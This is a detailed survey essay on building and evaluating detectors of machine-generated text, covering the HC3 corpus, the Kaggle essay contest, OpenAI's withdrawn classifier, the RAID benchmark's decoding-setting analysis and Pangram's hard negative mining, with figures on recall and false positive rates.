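By any of these counts, HC3 had far more ChatGPT text than the roughly 2,000 GPT-3 samples that OpenAI had published. But it lacked variety. Reddit users wrote 88% of the English human answers, and all the machine answers came from ChatGPT in the weeks after its launch. Guo and colleagues acknowledged that they needed more text from more sources, in more styles and languages. They attributed the shortfall to limited time and resources, not to restrictions on ChatGPT.

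They also left the human answers much shorter than ChatGPT's. The English human answers averaged 142 words and ChatGPT's averaged 198. On the WikiQA questions the averages were 35 and 132, so a detector could do fairly well there by counting words.

### What the HC3 detectors learned

Guo and colleagues built two main kinds of detector. One was a fine-tuned RoBERTa. The other used a measurement from GLTR, in which a small GPT-2 predicted each token of the text. It counted how many of the actual tokens ranked in GPT-2's top 10, how many ranked from 11 to 100, how many from 101 to 1,000, and how many lower. A logistic regression classified the text from those four counts. The method did not need ChatGPT's token probabilities because it used those of GPT-2, an open model.

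The table gives F1 scores in English for each detector, trained either on full answers or on the same answers cut into single sentences.

| Detector and training text | Tested on full answers | Tested on single sentences |
|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, full answers | 0.998 | 0.819 |
| RoBERTa, sentences | 0.994 | 0.984 |
| GLTR counts, full answers | 0.983 | 0.716 |
| GLTR counts, sentences | 0.863 | 0.882 |

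RoBERTa was nearly perfect on full answers but much worse on single sentences, until the researchers trained it on sentences. They needed no more text from ChatGPT for this, because they could split the answers they already had. Showing the detector the question along with the answer raised the F1 of the version trained on full answers from 0.82 to 0.93 on English sentences, but slightly hurt the Chinese version.

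The researchers also tried deleting every sentence containing a phrase that gave away the writer, such as "AI assistant" on ChatGPT's side and "Hmm" or "Nope" on the human side. A RoBERTa model trained on full answers with those sentences removed did as well as before on full answers, and its F1 on single sentences rose from 0.82 to 0.87. Without the easy clues, it had apparently learned something that carried over better to short passages. Its results still varied by source, with an F1 for identifying ChatGPT's sentences of 0.93 on the Reddit questions, which dominate the corpus, and only 0.27 on the WikiQA ones.

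HC3's test answers came from the same sources, prompts and model as its training answers, so a score of 0.998 is less impressive than it looks. People could also learn to spot ChatGPT's early style. Shown one English answer at a time, eight volunteers who often used ChatGPT caught 81% of its answers, while nine who had never heard of it caught 48%. A later version of *Multi-Level Knowledge Distillation for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Text* (2022) describes a method that learns without labels and performs about as well on HC3 as the supervised RoBERTa, so labels were evidently not essential on this corpus.

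Guo and colleagues warned that users could get past their detectors by asking ChatGPT to write like Shakespeare, since the training data contained only its default style. Su and colleagues (2023) found in *HC3 Plus* that detection was also harder when a model had summarised, translated or paraphrased a text, because these tasks fix most of the meaning in advance. Corpora of the time mostly contained answers to questions, so they built a larger one that covered these tasks. The RAID benchmark later tested a detector trained on ChatGPT text against a much wider range of models. HC3's builders could have collected all these kinds of ChatGPT text through its web page, but it would have taken more work.

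### A contest with three machine-generated essays

At the end of October 2023 the data-science site Kaggle opened a contest called "LLM - Detect AI Generated Text" (LLM stands for large language model). Entrants had to tell students' school essays from essays written by models. The training essays answered two assignments, one about limiting car use and the other about the Electoral College. Students had written 1,375 of these essays and models only three.

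The test file didn't help either, since a copy posted by tddschn has three rows of filler such as "Aaa bbb ccc." Kaggle kept the real test set of about 9,000 essays hidden, ran the entrants' programs on it, and ranked them by AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. Entrants did not know which models had written the hidden essays. *LLM - Detect AI Generated Text Dataset*, sunilthite's set of 29,145 essays for the contest, mentions only "a variety of LLMs" in its description.

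Entrants could easily find human essays in the PERSUADE corpus, which has more than 25,000 argumentative essays by American students in grades 6 to 12. Work on the corpus began long before ChatGPT, according to The Learning Agency's history of the project. Entrants therefore needed only machine-written essays, which they produced quickly. By 2 November the Kaggle user thedrcat (2023) was offering "A dataset you can actually train on", which combined PERSUADE with two collections of ChatGPT essays and text from two large open-weight models, Llama 2 70B and Falcon 180B. The dataset later added essays from the open model Mistral 7B and from Anthropic's closed model Claude.

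Another user, carlmcbrideellis, combined 14,247 human essays with 3,004 machine ones, some from Google's closed model PaLM, in *LLM: 7 Prompt Training Dataset*. The same user then generated 4,900 more with Mistral 7B and published them as *LLM: Mistral-7B Instruct Texts*. One person running a small open model thus produced more machine essays than the earlier set had gathered from several contributors.

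Building datasets quickly led to mistakes. The ChatGPT collection that alejopaullier contributed in *DAIGT* had 2,421 student texts and 2,421 machine texts, but its maker had to post a correction because the column labelled as machine-generated held the student essays. Any detector already trained on that column had learned to classify student writing as machine-generated. Thorat (2026), in *Team DACTYL at PAN 2026*, also warns that combining training datasets does not always help and can encourage a detector to learn shortcuts. Recognising which source an essay came from would be one such shortcut.

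### What the leading entrants did with open models

The fifth-placed entrant built one of the largest corpora in the contest, with about 1.07 million machine texts. More than twenty open models generated them on three consumer graphics cards. Most were continuations of documents from the Pile, a public collection of varied text, and SlimPajama, a similar collection. The entrant also generated about 327,000 essays on the assignments in PERSUADE, some with models fine-tuned to write like the students.

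The essays were much less useful for training than the general documents, even though the hidden test set consisted of school essays. Detectors trained only on the essays did poorly on the hidden test, and larger detectors did no better. The entrant eventually limited the essays to 1% of the training mixture, while text from the Pile made up between 62% and 99% of it in the best models. By then the entrant had trained on up to 1.4 million documents and doubted that more would help without greater variety. The twelfth-placed entrant had a similar experience and replaced essays on the PERSUADE assignments with about 410,000 continuations of diverse web pages, mostly generated by versions of Mistral and Llama 2.

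Open weights helped here because they let entrants respond to a detector's mistakes. The fifth-placed entrant at first chose temperatures evenly between 0 and 2, then found that detectors did worst on text generated near 1 and concentrated later runs there. OpenAI had made a similar correction for GPT-2 in 2019, but outsiders with a few thousand GPT-3 texts could not.

The entrant also looked for human-written texts that detectors mistook for machine-generated ones. Two detectors screened 1.5 million web documents, and the roughly 125,000 human-written ones that looked most machine-generated went into the training pool. This technique, called hard negative mining, seemed to help the detectors that read short passages and made little difference to those that read longer ones.

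The winning team's code, *llm-detect-ai*, relied on open models too. The team fine-tuned nine model families, including GPT-2, BLOOM, Falcon, Llama and Mistral, on PERSUADE to produce student-like essays. It then trained several detectors, including large language models adapted for classification and a smaller model, DeBERTa, that learned to rank essays. The README doesn't attribute the win to any one component or list separate scores for them, so it is unclear whether the imitation essays won the contest. The twelfth-placed entrant also tried imitation and found that it lowered the quality of the essays without making them harder to detect.

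The sixth-placed entrant trained a classifier on human essays alone. The entrant used Phi-2, an open model, to measure how predictable each essay was, and the classifier learned the normal range of these measurements. It treated anything outside that range as suspicious. The entrant also used one of the community's pooled corpora to choose which measurements to keep, so the method still needed some labelled text, but far less than a supervised detector usually does.

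The scores should be read with some caution. During the contest, Kaggle ranked entries publicly on part of the hidden test, then used the rest to decide the final places. CLIST (2024), a site that tracks programming contests, lists an entry that climbed 1,023 places between the two rankings to finish eighth with an AUC of 0.96, although its score had barely changed. Most of the others near the top of CLIST's list lost 0.05 or more, which suggests that many entrants had tuned their detectors to the public part of the test.

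Some entrants also learned from the test set. The twelfth-placed entry gave 85% of the weight in its final score to a word-statistics model whose vocabulary came from the hidden essays. The 21st-placed entrant labelled the test essays that an early detector was most confident about and added them to the training data, which raised the public AUC from 0.975 to 0.982, and then to 0.983 when repeated. A teacher checking a single essay does not have thousands of others from the same models to compare it with.

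Even so, entrants in this contest did not lack labelled text for long. They began with three machine-written essays and had thousands within days, and the most ambitious had over a million by the end. It is harder to tell how well detectors trained on open models caught essays from closed ones, because entrants were not told which models had written the test essays.

### OpenAI's classifier

On 31 January 2023, soon after HC3 appeared, OpenAI released a free detector on its website. Fortune (2023) described the launch as a response to weeks of worry about cheating in schools and colleges. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's safety team, told reporters that the method "is imperfect and it will be wrong sometimes".

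OpenAI's *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023) describes a language model fine-tuned on pairs of human and machine text about the same topic. OpenAI took the human text from several sources it believed to be free of machine writing. These included the data it used to train its language models, and answers people had written to prompts submitted to InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT. OpenAI split each human text into a prompt and a response, then generated responses to the same prompt with a variety of its own and other organisations' models.

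OpenAI tested the classifier on what it called a "challenge set" of English texts. The classifier caught 26% of the machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. If a school checked 1,000 essays, 100 of them written by ChatGPT, the classifier would at those rates flag 26 machine essays and 81 that students had written themselves, so about three in four flags would be wrong.

OpenAI advised against using the classifier as the main basis for a decision and called it very unreliable on texts under 1,000 characters, or perhaps 170 English words. It also warned that results were worse in other languages, that users could edit text to escape detection, and that the classifier could be highly confident but wrong on texts unlike its training data. The 9% false positive rate is an average, and may have been higher for people writing in a second language, whose work other detectors too often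 flagged as machine-generated.

On 20 July 2023 OpenAI withdrew the classifier, citing its "low rate of accuracy". Times Higher Education's *OpenAI shelves chatbot text detector over accuracy concerns* (2023) noted that the company did this quietly, and that universities had come to depend heavily on such tools. The plagiarism-checking company Turnitin said that customers had run 65 million essays through its detector in three months. If they had used a detector with a 9% false positive rate, and students had written all the essays themselves, it would have wrongly flagged nearly six million.

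### Why full access was not enough

OpenAI had none of the access problems that outsiders complain about. It held the weights of ChatGPT and GPT-3, knew the settings used to generate its customers' text, and could generate training examples without needing permission or paying API fees. It also had a vast amount of human writing. If detector builders lacked only access, OpenAI should have produced a good detector.

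The classifier's poor result does not show that access was worthless. OpenAI published neither the training pairs nor the challenge set, so outsiders could not run their own detectors on the same texts, and those detectors might have done even worse. The classifier's 26% also can't be fairly compared with the near-perfect scores on HC3, because Guo and colleagues tested on answers much like those they had trained on, whereas a challenge set is presumably hard by design. A closer comparison is the classifier's AUC on OpenAI's validation set, which The Decoder gives as 0.97. Its AUC on the challenge set was 0.66. An earlier detector, probably the one OpenAI had released for GPT-2, scored 0.95 and 0.43 on the same two sets, so the new classifier improved on difficult text from worse than guessing to somewhat better than guessing.

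OpenAI set a high threshold on its website so that the classifier would flag a text only when very confident. This partly explains the 26% recall, but not the AUC of 0.66, which measures performance across all thresholds. If the curve that plots recall (*t*) against the false positive rate (*f*) bows outward, as such curves usually do, the area under it is at least (1 + *t* − *f*)/2 for any point on the curve, which is also the balanced accuracy at that threshold. Balanced accuracy therefore could not have exceeded about 66% at any threshold. At the reported rates it was 58.5%. A lower threshold would have caught more machine text, but it would also have wrongly flagged more human writing, and the false positive rate was already 9%.

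A better defence is that OpenAI trained the classifier on the wrong corpus. The fall from 0.97 to 0.66 is what one would expect if the challenge texts differed from the training pairs, and OpenAI itself warned of errors on unfamiliar text. Answers written for InstructGPT prompts, for example, may have been poor training data for recognising how a fifteen-year-old writes about the Electoral College. But if so, access to the models was not the main problem. OpenAI could have generated any amount of machine text to match a better human collection, but it needed to know which human texts, prompts and edits the classifier would encounter in use, and it could not learn that from ChatGPT's weights.

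OpenAI had also set itself a broader task. Its classifier was meant to recognise text from many organisations' models, including some whose weights OpenAI did not have, while the HC3 detectors had to recognise only ChatGPT's. The company may also not have tried very hard, since it described the classifier as a work in progress and said it wanted to learn whether imperfect tools were useful. Without the training data, outsiders cannot tell how much each of these factors contributed to the classifier's failure.

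When OpenAI withdrew the classifier, it said it was researching "more effective provenance techniques for text", meaning ways to establish where a text came from, such as watermarks.

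## RAID: how closed interfaces shape a benchmark of six million texts

Before OpenAI withdrew its classifier in July 2023, researchers had begun publishing corpora of text from many models, so that others could train a detector on text from some models and test it on text from the rest. RAID, published in 2024, was the largest such corpus at the time. Its text from open models differs from its text from closed models because of what the owners of closed models let outsiders do.

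### Corpora with many generators

*M4* contains 147,895 texts in seven languages, of which people wrote 35,798. Four of its six generators were closed models, three from OpenAI and one from Cohere, and these four produced three-quarters of the machine text. MAGE, with 27 generators, is about three times as large. Ayoobi, Shahriar and Mukherjee (2025), in *Beyond Easy Wins*, count 154,000 human and 295,000 machine texts in it, nearly twice as many machine texts as Gritsai and colleagues report. They put the English part of M4GT-Bench, the successor to M4, at 65,000 human and 88,000 machine texts.

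Researchers found with all three corpora that detectors were excellent on genres and generators in their training data but much worse on others. In *M4*, a multilingual version of RoBERTa scored 99.6% on Reddit answers and 100% on scientific abstracts after training on ChatGPT text in the same genres. People with a background in language technology averaged 77% and 72% on samples of the same material. When the genre or generator was new, detectors tended to mistake machine text for human writing.

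The problem persists with newer models. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* describes classifiers that reached an F1 of 0.97 on data from one 2025 contest and 0.80 on data from another, but did substantially worse when tested across genres and generators. The human writing in the first contest was largely fiction, some of it by authors asked to disguise their style, while the second drew on sites such as Wikipedia and Reddit. The classifiers relied most on markedly different features in the two datasets, so much of what they learned probably reflected differences between the collections.

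Builders of these corpora varied the model and the genre but paid little attention to decoding settings. *RAID* (Dugan, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) compared twelve earlier corpora and found that none varied these settings and some didn't list them. Yet OpenAI had shown in 2019 that changing a decoding setting could make a nearly perfect GPT-2 detector no better than guessing.

### How RAID was built

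Dugan and colleagues, most of them at the University of Pennsylvania, started with 14,971 human texts in eight genres: scientific abstracts, book summaries, BBC news, poems, recipes, Reddit posts, film reviews and Wikipedia introductions. They took nearly 2,000 texts from each genre except film reviews, where they could find only 1,143. The abstracts all date from 2023 or later, so that no model could have memorised them. But ChatGPT was already available by then, and some researchers may have used it to write their abstracts.

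The team gave each generator only the title of the human text. Chat models received an instruction such as "Write a recipe for", followed by the name of the dish. Base models, which only continue text, received an opening line announcing the full text of a recipe with that name. The prompts did not specify a length or style, because the team wanted the output ordinary users would get. As a result, GPT-3's texts average only 186 tokens, compared with 379 for the human texts. Anyone who trains a detector on RAID has to account for this difference, since length alone can hint at whether a text is human.

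Six of the eleven generators are open: GPT-2, the base and chat versions of Mistral 7B and MPT-30B, and the chat version of Llama 2 70B. The closed ones are GPT-3, ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Cohere's "command" model, which counts as two because the team used separate interfaces for plain generation and chat.

The team then altered every text in eleven ways that someone might use to hide its origin, such as switching to British spelling, deleting articles or paraphrasing the whole passage. These alterations need only the finished text, so the team could apply them as easily to output from closed models as to output from open ones. Counting the unaltered original, each text has twelve versions, so the initial 509,014 machine texts and 14,971 human texts become 6,287,820 in the full RAID dataset.

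### Four settings for open models, two for closed ones

Each open model wrote four texts for every title. For the first, it always chose the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. For the second, it sampled at a temperature of 1 with no truncation. The other two repeated these settings but added a repetition penalty, which makes a model less likely to reuse tokens. The closed models wrote only the first two kinds of text because their APIs did not offer the same penalty.

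| | Generators | Texts from each | Total | Share of machine texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 6 | 14,971 × 4 = 59,884 | 359,304 | 71% |
| Closed | 5 | 14,971 × 2 = 29,942 | 149,710 | 29% |

With all four settings, the closed generators would have supplied 45%.

OpenAI's API had its own penalties, but they work differently. Before choosing a token, a model gives each candidate a score, *s*. At temperature *T*, a candidate's probability is proportional to exp(*s*/*T*). If a token has already appeared, the penalty in RAID divides its score by 1.2, while OpenAI's "presence penalty" subtracts a fixed amount.

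Suppose the temperature is 1 and the model is choosing between a word it has already used, with a score of 6, and a new word, with a score of 5. Without a penalty, it picks the used word 73% of the time. Dividing the used word's score by 1.2 lowers it to 5 and makes the two words equally likely, as does subtracting 1. If the scores are instead 12 and 11, subtracting 1 still makes the words equally likely, but dividing by 1.2 lowers the used word's score to 10 and its chance to 27%. Because the amount that division removes depends on the score, no fixed subtraction can match it at every step.

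Dugan and colleagues could still have added OpenAI's penalty as a separate setting, since OpenAI had published the formula. But as of May 2024 Cohere had not documented how its presence penalty worked, although the team had asked, so they could not have described it with any confidence.

Closed models were nonetheless quicker to sample. The team collected its text from GPT-3, GPT-4 and Cohere in two days, 1 and 2 November 2023, while generating text from the open models took 32 graphics processors until 15 November. Dugan and colleagues put the total at 14,872 processor-hours. That figure must be approximate, because 32 processors running continuously for 15 days provide only 11,520. Llama 2 70B took more than half of the reported total and produced about seven texts per processor-hour, compared with about 178 for the two Mistral models. Open weights saved the team API fees, but running a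 large model brought substantial hardware costs instead.

### What trained detectors caught

The team tested twelve existing detectors and did not train any on RAID, because it wanted to know how well they worked on unfamiliar text. For each detector and genre, the team set the threshold so that about 5% of the human texts were wrongly flagged. The table shows how much unaltered machine text five of the detectors then caught. This measure is recall, though Dugan and colleagues call it accuracy. The five are OpenAI's large GPT-2 detector, the HC3 detector of Guo and colleagues, RADAR, GPTZero and Originality. RADAR was trained against a paraphrasing model that was itself trained to fool it. GPTZero and Originality are commercial products whose makers keep their training data private.

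| Detector | GPT-2 (open) | Mistral, base (open) | Mistral, chat (open) | Llama 2, chat (open) | GPT-3 (closed) | ChatGPT (closed) | GPT-4 (closed) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, for GPT-2 | 96.3% | 47.6% | 60.5% | 56.7% | 72.4% | 53.7% | 33.8% |
| HC3, for ChatGPT | 36.7% | 17.7% | 69.9% | 70.1% | 54.2% | 66.1% | 30.0% |
| RADAR | 64.7% | 54.1% | 83.6% | 78.5% | 88.6% | 82.1% | 76.0% |
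| GPTZero | 38.8% | 28.9% | 95.6% | 98.5% | 70.1% | 99.4% | 97.1% |
| Originality | 99.1% | 71.0% | 95.5% | 94.7% | 98.2% | 98.2% | 89.9% |

OpenAI's detector caught 96.3% of the texts from GPT-2, the model whose output it was trained on, but only about a third of those from GPT-4. This fits the pattern of earlier years, when detectors built for one model worked poorly on later ones.

The HC3 detector's result is more surprising. It was nearly perfect on HC3's own test answers but caught only 66.1% of ChatGPT's texts in RAID, fewer than it caught from the chat versions of Mistral and Llama. The RAID texts came from a later version of ChatGPT, released in June 2023. HC3 contained plenty of ChatGPT text, but it consisted of answers to questions, so most of RAID's genres were new to the detector. Across all eleven generators, it did best on scientific abstracts, catching 72.3% of them. It caught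 5.9% of the machine-written recipes, hardly more than the 5% of human recipes that it wrongly flagged.

Choosing a threshold for this detector would also be hard. Its scores run from 0 to 1, and to hold the false positive rate at 5%, the team had to set the threshold at 0.007 for abstracts and 0.998 for recipes. At the obvious threshold of 0.5, the detector wrongly flagged 15.8% of all human texts. A user therefore needs labelled human writing in the right genre to set the threshold, even if somebody else has trained the detector.

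RADAR's average conceals an even larger difference between genres. It caught 99.9% of ChatGPT's news articles but only 0.4% of its film reviews.

The difference between base and chat models explains more of the table than the difference between open and closed ones. GPTZero caught 95.6% of the text from Mistral's chat version and 28.9% from its base version, though both are equally open. Most people use chat models, so a company that sells detectors has good reason to concentrate on them. A spammer could therefore evade detection more easily by downloading a base model.

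The altered texts are further evidence that detectors respond to how closely a text resembles their training data. Paraphrasing the machine text raised the recall of OpenAI's GPT-2 detector from 56.7% to 72.9%. Dugan and colleagues suggest this is because the paraphrasing program was built on T5, a model from the same period as GPT-2 that had learned from similar data. Replacing letters with lookalikes from other alphabets cut Originality's recall from 85.0% to 9.3% but left GPTZero's almost unchanged.

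### Why the missing setting matters

Dugan and colleagues found that the repetition penalty lowered average recall by up to 38 points within groups of similar detectors, and some individual detectors lost more. OpenAI's detector caught 98.5% of greedily decoded text from the open base models without the penalty and 43.0% with it. Two zero-shot detectors, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, caught under 1% of sampled text from those models with the penalty.

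This also distorts comparisons between open and closed models, because the headline figures average the open models over four settings, two of which make detection much harder, and the closed models over only the two easier ones. Dugan and colleagues also report recall for each setting, which allows a fairer comparison. The next table averages those figures for the chat models, of which Llama, Mistral and MPT are open and ChatGPT, GPT-4 and Cohere are closed.

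| Detector | Open chat models, all four settings | Open chat models, the two shared settings | Closed chat models, the two shared settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's, for GPT-2 | 53% | 76% | 48% |
| HC3, for ChatGPT | 64% | 78% | 49% |
| RADAR | 80% | 87% | 78% |
| GPTZero | 93% | 99% | 90% |
| Originality | 89% | 98% | 93% |

In the headline figures, OpenAI's detector does about as well on closed chat models as on open ones, and Originality does better on the closed ones. With the settings matched, all five detectors do worse on the closed models, and the gap for OpenAI's detector grows from 5 points to 28.

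These results don't clearly support the claim that closing models makes detection harder, because the models were not of similar quality. GPT-4 was the strongest model available, and it was the hardest of the three closed chat models to detect for OpenAI's detector, the HC3 detector and RADAR. GPTZero caught nearly everything from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and its shortfall on closed chat models came almost entirely from Cohere. The results for models without chat tuning are mixed. At the shared settings, GPTZero caught 42% of the text from open ones and 57% from closed ones, while Originality caught 94% and 89%. The HC3 detector had trained on a lot of ChatGPT text and still did much worse on the closed chat models, so a lack of text from closed models can't be the whole explanation.

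The absence of RAID's penalty from the closed half is realistic, because GPT-4 users could not apply it either. However, they could apply OpenAI's own penalties, and RAID contains no text generated with those. If OpenAI's penalties affect detectors nearly as much as RAID's does, the recall figures for closed models overstate how well detectors catch text from API customers who use them.

### The choice of models since 2024

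Cost has influenced some later choices of generators. Ayoobi and colleagues, at the University of Houston, collected 87,500 human texts from before 2021 and had seven small open models, each with at most 9 billion parameters, rephrase every text, producing 612,500 machine texts. They left out ChatGPT and Claude because they could not afford them, and acknowledged that including such widely used models would have made the benchmark more comprehensive. Their corpus has more machine texts than RAID has before alteration, but it covers fewer of the models people use.

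*OpenTuringBench* (2025) makes the opposite complaint, that detection research has concentrated on closed commercial models and neglected open ones, especially recent ones. It notes that the model-sharing site Hugging Face hosted more than 170,000 open text-generation models in early 2025. The benchmark has 543,091 texts, and all the machine-generated ones come from open models. It uses the control that open weights allow to add test sets generated at higher temperatures and with versions of Llama and Qwen that were about nine times larger.

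Those tests mostly concerned attribution, or naming the model that wrote a text. On this task, the benchmark's own detector had an F1 of 0.997 at the default settings. It scored 0.995 on the larger models, but only 0.838 at a temperature of 1. Telling human from machine text was much easier, with F1 scores consistently above 0.9.

The complaint that open models are neglected is partly justified, since HC3 contains only ChatGPT's output and most of M4's machine text comes from closed models. It applies less to RAID, where open models supply 71% of the machine text. Whether researchers lack suitable corpora depends on which models they care about.

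Two corpora from 2026 sample several closed models each. Qing, Wu and colleagues (2026) built one of them, *C-ReD*, for Chinese. It contains 12,997 human texts and 115,613 from nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Pro. They used APIs for all nine, even DeepSeek-R1, whose weights anyone can download. For a very large model, an API can be easier to use even when the weights are public.

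Their experiments show how much suitable training text can help. OpenAI's GPT-2 detectors, trained on English, worked poorly on Chinese. On academic writing by GPT-4o, the large version had an AUC of 0.40, worse than guessing, and fine-tuning on the new corpus raised it to 0.99. Qing and colleagues trained the detectors on text from seven of the models and kept Claude and Gemini for testing. The detectors also improved greatly on those two, though they remained slightly less accurate than on the seven training models. DeepSeek-R1 was the hardest of the seven to detect. The researchers attribute this to its step-by-step reasoning before answering, which they say made its prose more coherent.

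In *Beyond Global Scalars*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduce MOSAIC, a benchmark that uses the leading models of the day. It pairs 16,000 human texts with versions rewritten by GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, MiniMax M2.7, GLM-5.0 and Kimi K2.5. They class the first four as closed. They designed the rewriting prompts to make detection difficult, so the scores are lower than on ordinary text.

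The team's own detector had an AUC of 0.80 to 0.84 on the closed models and about 0.86 on the two open ones. At a false positive rate of 5%, it caught 51% of GPT-5.4's text and 63% of Kimi's. The detector did not use the open models' weights. It scored every text with the same small model, Qwen2-0.5B, and had not been trained on any of MOSAIC's rewrites. The gap must therefore come from the texts themselves, and perhaps from the closed models' greater ability.

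Li and colleagues also varied the amount of training data. The detector's AUC on MOSAIC was 0.71 with 100 pairs of human and machine-polished texts, 0.83 with 500, and only 0.87 with 5,000. The extra pairs were of the same kind as the first ones and contained none of MOSAIC's disguises, so we can infer little from these results about the effect of more varied data.

Such differences between corpora make it hard to say which detector is best. In *Spotlights and Blindspots*, Stowe and Patil (2026) used seven English test sets and three collections of creative human writing to test 15 existing detection models and seven they had trained themselves. The models' rankings varied greatly with the dataset and the measure. Detectors generally did poorly on unfamiliar human writing in areas where mistakes have serious consequences.

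### What an affordable API still leaves out

The two corpora from 2026 show that some academic and company teams can now pay for the leading closed models, but paying doesn't give them the same freedom to experiment that Dugan and colleagues had with open ones. That group compared the base and chat versions of Mistral and MPT and found that chat tuning made an enormous difference to GPTZero's performance. They couldn't make this comparison for GPT-4 because they had only the chat version.

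Dataset builders also don't always use the settings available to them. Li and colleagues generated MOSAIC at the default settings, except with GLM-5.0, where they used the developer's recommended ones. They could have run the two open models with a repetition penalty but did not. MOSAIC therefore provides no evidence on whether detectors of text from current models still have the weakness that RAID exposed, and closed APIs are only part of the reason.

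Many closed APIs also don't return the full token probabilities. The detector that Li and colleagues built needs these, so it takes them from a substitute model, Qwen2-0.5B. Their results suggest that a substitute can work tolerably well even when it is far smaller than the model that wrote the text. The results don't show how much better the detector would have been with the real probabilities, because the team used the substitute for the open models too.

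The most lasting problem with closed models is that they can be withdrawn. OpenAI had withdrawn RAID's version of GPT-3 by 4 January 2024, about two months after the team finished with it, so Dugan and colleagues can no longer add GPT-3 texts in new genres. They can't safely add Cohere texts either, because Cohere did not number the versions of its model, and today's "command" may not be the one they sampled. To extend the Cohere part of the benchmark consistently, they would have to regenerate all of it. It is also slightly uncertain which GPT-3 model they used, because their paper gives it as text-davinci-003 in one part and text-davinci-002 in another, and outsiders can no longer run the two models to check. The six open models can still produce new text under exactly the old settings.

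A saved corpus makes up for some of this. In 2026, Qing and colleagues could test their detectors on Chinese answers by text-davinci-003 because M4 had preserved them. Training on the question-and-answer part of their own corpus raised the large detector's AUC on those answers from 0.40 to 0.74. But a saved corpus holds only the genres, prompts and settings that somebody thought to include while the model was available.

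RAID's measurement of false positives depends on its human-written texts, so better access to models would not have improved it. Altered copies of a human text are not independent of the original, so only 14,971 of the six million texts count for this purpose. If a detector flagged none of them, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper bound on its false positive rate at about 1 in 5,000. For a single genre with 2,000 texts, the bound would be about 1 in 670.

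## Pangram: 28 million human documents and the point where more data stops helping

Pangram Labs, a start-up in Brooklyn, sells a supervised detector called Pangram. Unlike OpenAI, the company owned no popular language model and had no inside access to the closed ones. Yet its detector flags far less human writing as machine-generated than OpenAI's withdrawn classifier did, both in the company's own tests and in tests by others. In *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier*, the company's founders, Emi and Spero (2024), credit their data and training method more than the network's design. They also describe an experiment in which adding more data of the same kind stopped helping.

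### The human documents

Emi and Spero gathered about 28 million documents written by people, nearly 1,900 times as many as RAID contains. Business and product reviews account for 15 million of them, books for 7 million, and scientific papers for 3 million. There are a million Wikipedia articles, a million answers to questions, 500,000 news articles, 300,000 pieces of creative writing, and 165,000 texts by people learning English. Student writing, the genre that schools most want to check, accounts for only 23,000 documents, less than a thousandth of the total, and e-mail for 16,000.

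All the documents date from 2021 or earlier, and their licences allow commercial use. E-mail is scarce because it is private and full of personal details. For their e-mail tests, Emi and Spero used messages from Enron, an energy company whose executives' mail became public through legal proceedings after it collapsed.

Pangram kept about 4 million documents out of training to measure false positives. By the 3/*n* rule, a detector that flagged none of them would have a false positive rate below one in a million.

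### Writing a mirror

For each human document in the training set, Pangram has a language model write a synthetic mirror. For a 90-word, four-star review of a pizzeria, the prompt would be something like "Write a 4 star review for Luigi's Pizza. Make the review around 90 words long." The two reviews share a subject, a rating and a rough length, so the classifier has to find some other difference between them.

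Generating a machine version of a student's essay takes two prompts. The first shows the model the essay and asks for a good title, and the second asks for an essay of the same length with that title. Some prompts also give the original's opening sentences and tell the model to start with them. This brings the model's style closer to the person's, so the two texts are harder to tell apart and the classifier learns more from them.

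Emi and Spero adjusted the prompts by hand for each genre to prevent giveaways such as "Sure, here is an essay", and filters removed any that still appeared.

An API that returns only text is enough for all of this. But Emi and Spero say that mirroring tens of millions of human documents would have cost far too much, so they had to choose which ones to mirror.

### Why random data stopped helping

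Pangram first trained a series of classifiers on larger and larger random samples. Performance levelled off at around 40,000 examples per genre, or about 400,000 in total, counting both the human documents and their mirrors. At 100,000 per genre, or a million in total, accuracy was still no higher than 98%.

The network stopped improving before it had gone through the training data once. Emi and Spero think this happened because most examples are too easy. After seeing a few machine-written reviews, the network can recognise nearly all the others, so it learns almost nothing from more of them.

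Easy examples contribute little under the usual training formula. Developers normally train a two-class classifier to minimise −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gives to the correct label. The network computes a score and converts it into that probability, and each example pushes the score with a strength proportional to 1 − *p*. If the network gives a human review a 99.9% probability of being human, 1 − *p* is 0.001. If it gives the correct label only a 10% probability, 1 − *p* is 0.9, so the push is 900 times as strong. Almost all the reviews in a random batch are of the first kind, so the network's weights barely change.

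The experiment used one network design and one pool of text, so it doesn't rule out gains from new genres, which Emi and Spero expected. Their result agrees with the experience of the fifth-placed entrant in the Kaggle contest, who came to doubt that more text would help without greater variety.

### Hard negative mining, step by step

Emi and Spero turned to hard negative mining, the search for misclassified human texts that the same Kaggle entrant had tried. Their version works as follows:

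1. They draw 40,000 examples at random for each of nine genres, 360,000 in total, and train a first model on human documents and mirrors. They leave e-mail out so that they can use it as a test of an unfamiliar genre.
2. They run this model over the large pool of human documents. Since people wrote everything in the pool, every document that the model flags is a false positive, and nobody has to check the labels by hand.
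3. They pick up to 10,000 false positives at random from each of eight genres. They skip student writing because they have too few examples.
4. They have a language model write a mirror of each one.
5. They add the false positives and their mirrors to the training set and train a new model on all of it.
6. They repeat the search with the new model, and stop when a round brings no improvement.

The mirrors in step 4 keep the detector from learning a new shortcut. If it often flagged formulaic Wikipedia entries about villages, and training added thousands of human-written ones, it might learn to label all such entries as human. Adding machine-written entries about the same villages means it has to learn other differences between human and machine text. A full round needs at most 80,000 new machine texts, about 0.3% of what mirroring the whole pool would require.

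The table gives the false positive rates that Emi and Spero report on held-out documents, before and after mining. The last column is an estimate of how many mistakes the first search could find, calculated by multiplying each genre's size by its initial false positive rate.

| Genre | Human documents | Before mining | After mining | Mistakes available to the first search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 15,000,000 | 1.81% | 0.02% | 272,000 |
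| Books | 7,000,000 | 0.85% | 0.01% | 60,000 |
| Scientific papers | 3,000,000 | 1.54% | 0.04% | 46,000 |
| Wikipedia | 1,000,000 | 5.34% | 0.05% | 53,000 |
| Questions and answers | 1,000,000 | 2.52% | 0.009% | 25,000 |
| News | 500,000 | 0.55% | 0.001% | 2,800 |
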